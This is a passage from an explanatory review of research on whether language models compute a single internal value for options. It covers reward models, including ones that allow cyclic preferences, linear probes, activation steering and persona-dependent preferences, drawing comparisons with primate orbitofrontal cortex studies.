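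Presenting each pair of options in both orders removes the average effect of position but can hide what the model is doing. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, always chose the first option. With both orders combined, every pair would come out at exactly 50–50, so a model that ignored the content of the options would pass the transitivity tests, as would random choice.

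A consistent ranking can also come from a single attribute. In the same experiments, when the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer as a student, price alone predicted every choice. One ranking would fit those choices perfectly, but they are no evidence that the model weighed price against anything else.

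## Looking for a value signal inside AI systems

Choices alone can't show whether a language model works out what each option is worth, so researchers have to examine its *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Engineers design only some networks to compute a value, so what researchers should expect to find depends on the system.

### Where engineers put the value

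Chatbot developers often train a *reward model*, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give each answer one number, its reward, so that the answers people prefer get higher numbers. The standard formula is:

p(A over B) = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, so an answer whose reward is one point higher than another's should win 73% of the time. This reward is a common currency for answers, and researchers can read it directly because it is the network's output.

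Actor-critic agents also have a built-in value, the critic's estimate of future reward. But the trained actor can choose without the critic, so finding a value in the critic doesn't show how the actor chooses.

A language model has no such output. It first learns to predict text and then usually learns from rewards. A single scale therefore shapes it during training, but it need not use one when it makes decisions. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that the training reward comes from outside the model and changes its weights directly, so the model doesn't need to represent that reward.

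There is still some reason to look. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start from an idealised agent that has learned the best possible policy while keeping some randomness in its choices. Its choice probabilities satisfy:

log p(action) = (value of the action − value of the situation) ÷ temperature

Subtracting this equation for one action from the equation for another cancels the value of the situation. If the agent takes A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, A must be worth one point more than B, but the two values could be 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. The probabilities therefore show how much better one action is than another, but not how good either is. Xu and colleagues use this only to motivate their search, since real language models are not ideal agents.

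A policy can also have a goal without any obvious measure of value. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues examined a network that had learned to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in a maze. They found eleven channels, grids of activations laid out like the maze, that marked where the cheese was rather than how much reaching it was worth. By editing these channels, they could partly redirect the mouse to other squares.

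### Reward models that allow cycles

Even in a reward model, the single number is a design choice. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, built one that gives each answer a reward and also a short list of numbers, and scores pairs of answers like this:

score of A against B = (reward of A − reward of B) + cyclic term

The logistic function then turns the score into a choice rate. The cyclic term combines the two lists so that swapping A and B reverses its sign. In the simplest version, each list is an arrow on a clock face, and the term is the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. If the arrows for A, B and C point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, each answer gets a bonus of 0.87 against the next one clockwise. A cycle appears only if the rewards are close enough together.

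| Rewards of A, B and C | A over B | B over C | A over C | Sum in the triangle inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 70% | 70% | 30% | 1.11 |
| 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 74% | 74% | 39% | 1.10 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 87% | 87% | 76% | 0.98 |

The first two rows show cycles. In the third row, the rewards outweigh the cyclic term, so the majority choices follow the ranking and the triangle inequality holds. Only strong stochastic transitivity fails, because A beats C less often than it beats B.

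Huang and colleagues rely on a theorem that any pairwise score of this kind splits in exactly one way into a ranking and a purely cyclic part. The ordinary reward model is the special case in which the cyclic part is zero, so it cannot represent cycles. An earlier design used only a cyclic term. However long its lists were, there was some cycle for which it could not represent another answer that beat every answer in the cycle. Adding a reward term solves this, because that answer can be given a high enough reward.

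The new reward model was more accurate than the ordinary one on a standard benchmark, by only 1.23% in the example the paper highlights. Huang and colleagues motivate the cyclic term partly with Tversky's experiments, but this gain is weak evidence that people's preferences cycle. A more flexible formula can predict better for other reasons, and Huang and colleagues single out its performance on ties, which are not cycles. Preference data also usually combine many judges, and the majority's choices can cycle even when no individual judge's choices do.

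They then trained language models to beat rival answers, gradually adding the cyclic part. In a perfect cycle no answer is best, so training aims for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. Each answer still has a single score at any moment, its chance of beating the answers the model currently gives, but that score changes as the model learns. Storing a fixed value for each answer would be even less useful to a model trained this way.

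### Reading a ranking from activations

Mazeika and colleagues, whose fitted rankings predicted the choices of large models well, also looked for those rankings inside the models. They used *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's activations, with the weights fitted to predict something of interest. They gave a model one event at a time, recorded its activations, and trained probes to predict the average and variance of the event's fitted value.

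In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted rankings, and probes on later layers generally did better. Because the models read each event on its own, information about the event's value was available before any comparison, as the common currency hypothesis requires. But Mazeika and colleagues did not change the activations along the probes' directions, so they could not tell whether the models used this information to choose.

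Ren and colleagues, whose 2026 study Williams reviews, did something similar with conversations. They put transcripts of two conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in them and asked which had made it happier or less sad. Probes on 12 models predicted 82.9% of the answers, compared with 84.6% for a ranking fitted directly to the answers. They also let models end conversations, which models tended to do more often when the conversation ranked low, though this link was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams notes that a model that had learned which topics are inappropriate might both end conversations about them and report disliking those conversations.

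The number a probe learns to predict also limits what it can find. Kalenscher and colleagues scored each gamble separately against each alternative, so their regressor preserved the cycles in people's choices. Mazeika and Ren gave each option one value, so their probes would produce a ranking even where choices cycled. Fitting one value per applicant, with equal noise, to the choices of Tversky's employer would give Ann, Bea and Cal the same value. A perfect probe would then rate the three applicants equally, although the employer never hesitates between any two of them.

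A fairer test would train one probe on a single value per option and another on scores that depend on which two options are being compared, then compare the probes on choices that neither was trained on.

### Changing the value and watching the choice

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 6,000 that included maths problems, stories and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a value to each task from these choices, then trained a probe to predict that value from the model's activations at the end of the task's text. For unseen tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted values at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the probe was tested on a topic left out of its training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

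To test whether the probe was picking up what a task was about instead of how much the model favoured it, Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. Normally, the probe scored the harmless version higher, by 4.52 points on average. When they told Gemma to play a cruel character, the probe scored the harmful version higher, by 1.15 points. A probe on a separate network that only encodes text still scored the harmless versions higher, though by a smaller margin. So the direction seems to follow what the model favours in its current role.

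They then tried *steering*, which means adding a direction to a network's activations while it runs. They added the probe's direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other, scaled to 6% of the activations' usual size. Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. In a network, unlike in a monkey's OFC, experimenters can raise one option without changing the other. When Gilg and colleagues changed only one task, the effect was about half as large.

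Steering can also affect a model's choice indirectly, by changing what the model writes beforehand. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) addressed this with two "zones", one of which the model processed under positive or negative steering. The researchers then switched the steering off and had the model choose between the zones. In a second experiment, the model wrote about both zones without steering, so the visible text was identical in every condition. Its choices still shifted, and stronger steering shifted them more.

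But a direction that can change choices may not be what normally determines them. When Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. Removing random directions changed more choices, up to a quarter of them. They suggest that the simplest explanation is that the choice depends on many other directions. Removing one direction out of 5,376 may also be too small a change to have much effect.

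The OFC experiments raised a similar puzzle. Stimulating the OFC shifted monkeys' choices, but silencing it left rats' familiar choices intact. Steering an AI system, like stimulating a brain area, can't show on its own that the system needs the signal to choose.

A direction can also predict a model's values well but have little effect on its choices. Qwen's probe predicted values better than Gemma's, but steering along it at a strength of 5% moved the rate of choosing the boosted task by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering in Qwen moved it by no more than 17. Gilg and colleagues tested only ten pairs in Qwen, and steering may work less well in its architecture, which sends each word through only some of the network. But *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of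 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed it.

Gilg and colleagues also studied how one network can produce several rankings. They had Gemma play six characters, including a mathematician and a slacker who avoids effort. The cruel character's ranking of tasks tended slightly to disagree with the normal assistant's, with a correlation of −0.15. Yet when a probe was trained on the assistant's choices, its predictions correlated with the cruel character's values at 0.24. Steering along the assistant's direction moved the choices of all six characters, on average from about 5% to about 95%. The characters ranked tasks differently but partly shared a way of representing "good", so a model that behaves like several evaluators may not contain a separate mechanism for each.

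This sharing is limited. A correlation of 0.24 is weak, and each probe's predictions were skewed towards the character it was trained on. When Gilg and colleagues trained a cruel character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in the prompt, probes hardly transferred in either direction (−0.10 and 0.05). The researchers suggest that a larger model may have room to represent its characters' preferences separately.

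### What else the direction could be

In both brain scans and neural networks, a signal that seems to follow value may instead follow confidence or importance. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) tested whether a model judges everything on one scale, as the common currency hypothesis suggests, or uses separate modules. They asked Qwen 2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements about values, and found the direction in which its activations varied most. Position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model supported a statement. Steering the activations along it also changed whether the model judged news headlines to be positive or negative.

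Steering also changed answers to factual questions. When steered towards the wrong answer about alphabetical order, the model reasoned that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes before "house". Lu and colleagues think the model represents "good" and "true" on a shared axis. The axis may more simply represent agreement, since supporting a statement and accepting a fact are both ways of saying yes. Gilg's probe, trained only on choices between tasks, also separated true statements from false ones. A scale for comparing options such as flats or snacks should have little to do with whether a statement is true.

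Xu and colleagues defined value as a model's chance of eventually answering a question correctly, and could predict it from less than 1% of the activations in a layer. Setting the most important 1% to zero in one layer cut a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 37.0%. Doing the same in another layer cut it to 1.2%. Zeroing the important activations barely changed the model's recall of simple facts, and zeroing random ones made almost no difference to its maths accuracy. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the activations they removed may simply have been unusually large. Even if the result holds up, the signal is closer to the confidence that Shapiro and Grafton found in vmPFC than to a preference between options.

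Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained language models to walk through a maze made of emojis, with a reward for reaching one emoji and a penalty for another. They found a direction in the models' activations by subtracting the average on other walks from the average on walks that ended in a penalty. On unrelated tasks, steering towards this direction made models doubt their own reasoning, refuse more requests and report less confidence in their answers. Steering had the same effects on models that had never seen the maze, so the training seems to have used a direction that was already there.

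Han and colleagues compare the direction to the common currency that Levy and Glimcher described. Williams objects that they measured the direction when an outcome arrived or was about to arrive. Han and colleagues did not find a separate value for each possible move or evidence that the model compared such values. The direction could represent how well things are going without helping the model to choose.

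Sometimes a prompt's wording alone can explain a probe's success. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, had Gemma 2 9B choose a number from 1 to 3, where higher numbers earned more points but the prompt attached pain to 3 or pleasure to 2. A probe distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the first layers, but one set contained the word "pain" and the other "pleasure", and simple word counts also separated them fairly well. Steering changed the model's leaning between 2 and 3 only in later layers, most strongly in the fifteenth of its 42. A probe's success in the first layers is therefore weak evidence of where the model decides.

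### Totals that nobody computes

A probe could report one value for each option even if the network only ever compared attributes. Suppose a network has the task of Tversky's employer and stores each applicant's IQ points above 100 in one activation and years of experience in another. It compares applicants one attribute at a time, counting a year of experience as two IQ points, and never computes a total for any applicant. A probe trained on its choices could learn weights of 1 and 2 for these attributes, and would then return 18 for Ann, 17 for Bea and 16 for Cal.

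Steering can't expose the mistake either. Adding the probe's direction to Bea's activations raises the first by 1 and the second by 2.

| | Ann | Bea | Bea after steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQ points above 100 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Years of experience | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 17 | 22 |
| Line by line, against Ann | – | 3 − 4 = −1 | 4 − 0 = +4 |

The employer picks Ann before the steering and Bea after it, by the same margin whether the network compares totals or single attributes. Gilg's steering result shows that the direction can influence choices, but the result would be the same if the direction were a blend of attributes that the network compares separately.

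Averaging makes such blends more likely. Perkins and Rich suspected that OFC neurons reported to track total value had been tracking one attribute that rose and fell with it. A probe trained on thousands of activations can combine many such attributes, and researchers often build steering directions by averaging over many prompts. Gilg and colleagues found signs of such blending in Gemma. They removed the probe's direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The later probes predicted the values of new tasks almost as well as the first, but failed on topics they had not seen. So several topic-specific features could stand in for value, though only the first direction worked across topics, which is some evidence for a more general signal.

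The largest language models' choices very rarely form cycles, but this consistency doesn't show that the models compute a total value for each option. Perkins and Rich's macaques chose as if they computed totals, while some of their OFC neurons compared single attributes. A language model could work the same way. Buchanan and Foster fitted a formula to models' choices between portfolios, expected return minus a penalty for risk. It would describe those choices equally well whether a network compared returns with returns and risks with risks or gave each portfolio a total.

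### What a network allows that a brain does not

Researchers have better ways to answer these questions in a network than in a brain. Electrodes sample only some neurons, and an fMRI voxel averages over a great many. Anyone with a model's weights can record, replace or remove any activation for any word. At four points in each of the first 16 layers, Bianco and Shiller read activations, added and removed directions, and replaced activations from one kind of prompt with the average from another.

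Researchers can also repeat a run, because a network with the same weights and input computes the same activations each time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A language model's answers normally vary because it draws the next word at random. A brain's value signal may fluctuate between two identical choices, and Kurtz-David and colleagues attributed inconsistent behaviour to such fluctuations. A language model's activations have no direct counterpart. If the value a probe reads for an option changes between two runs by more than rounding error, the input must have changed, such as the wording, the order of the options or the alternative offered.

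Most language models process text from left to right, so their activations for the first option can't depend on the second. A probe on the first option will therefore always find menu invariance, the property that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found in OFC, whether or not the model compares totals. Any comparison has to happen at the second option or later. Gilg and colleagues found tentative signs of where its result ends up. When they copied the activations at the end of one prompt into a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order, Gemma's choice flipped in most cases, though only within a narrow range of layers.

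Complete access brings its own difficulties. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on 4,000 tasks, but Gemma has 5,376 activations for each word. With more activations than tasks, software can nearly always find weights that fit the training data, so only tests on new tasks count as evidence. Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored their probes on the same prompts, and describe the results as applying only to those prompts. Strong steering can also push a network into states it never reaches on its own. When Gilg and colleagues raised the strength from 6% to 10%, about a tenth of Gemma's answers became incoherent. A value found in one kind of choice may also have no influence elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly.

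Because a model's runs can be repeated exactly, researchers could study cyclic choices with an experiment that nobody can run on a person. GPT-OSS 20B, whose weights are public, tended to spare an executive over an athlete, an old woman over the executive, and the athlete over the old woman. A researcher could present the athlete first and the old woman second, record the model's activations for the old woman, and insert them into a run that pairs her with the executive. The model should still spare her if the activations hold one fixed value for her, but should now spare the executive if they hold the result of comparing her with the athlete.
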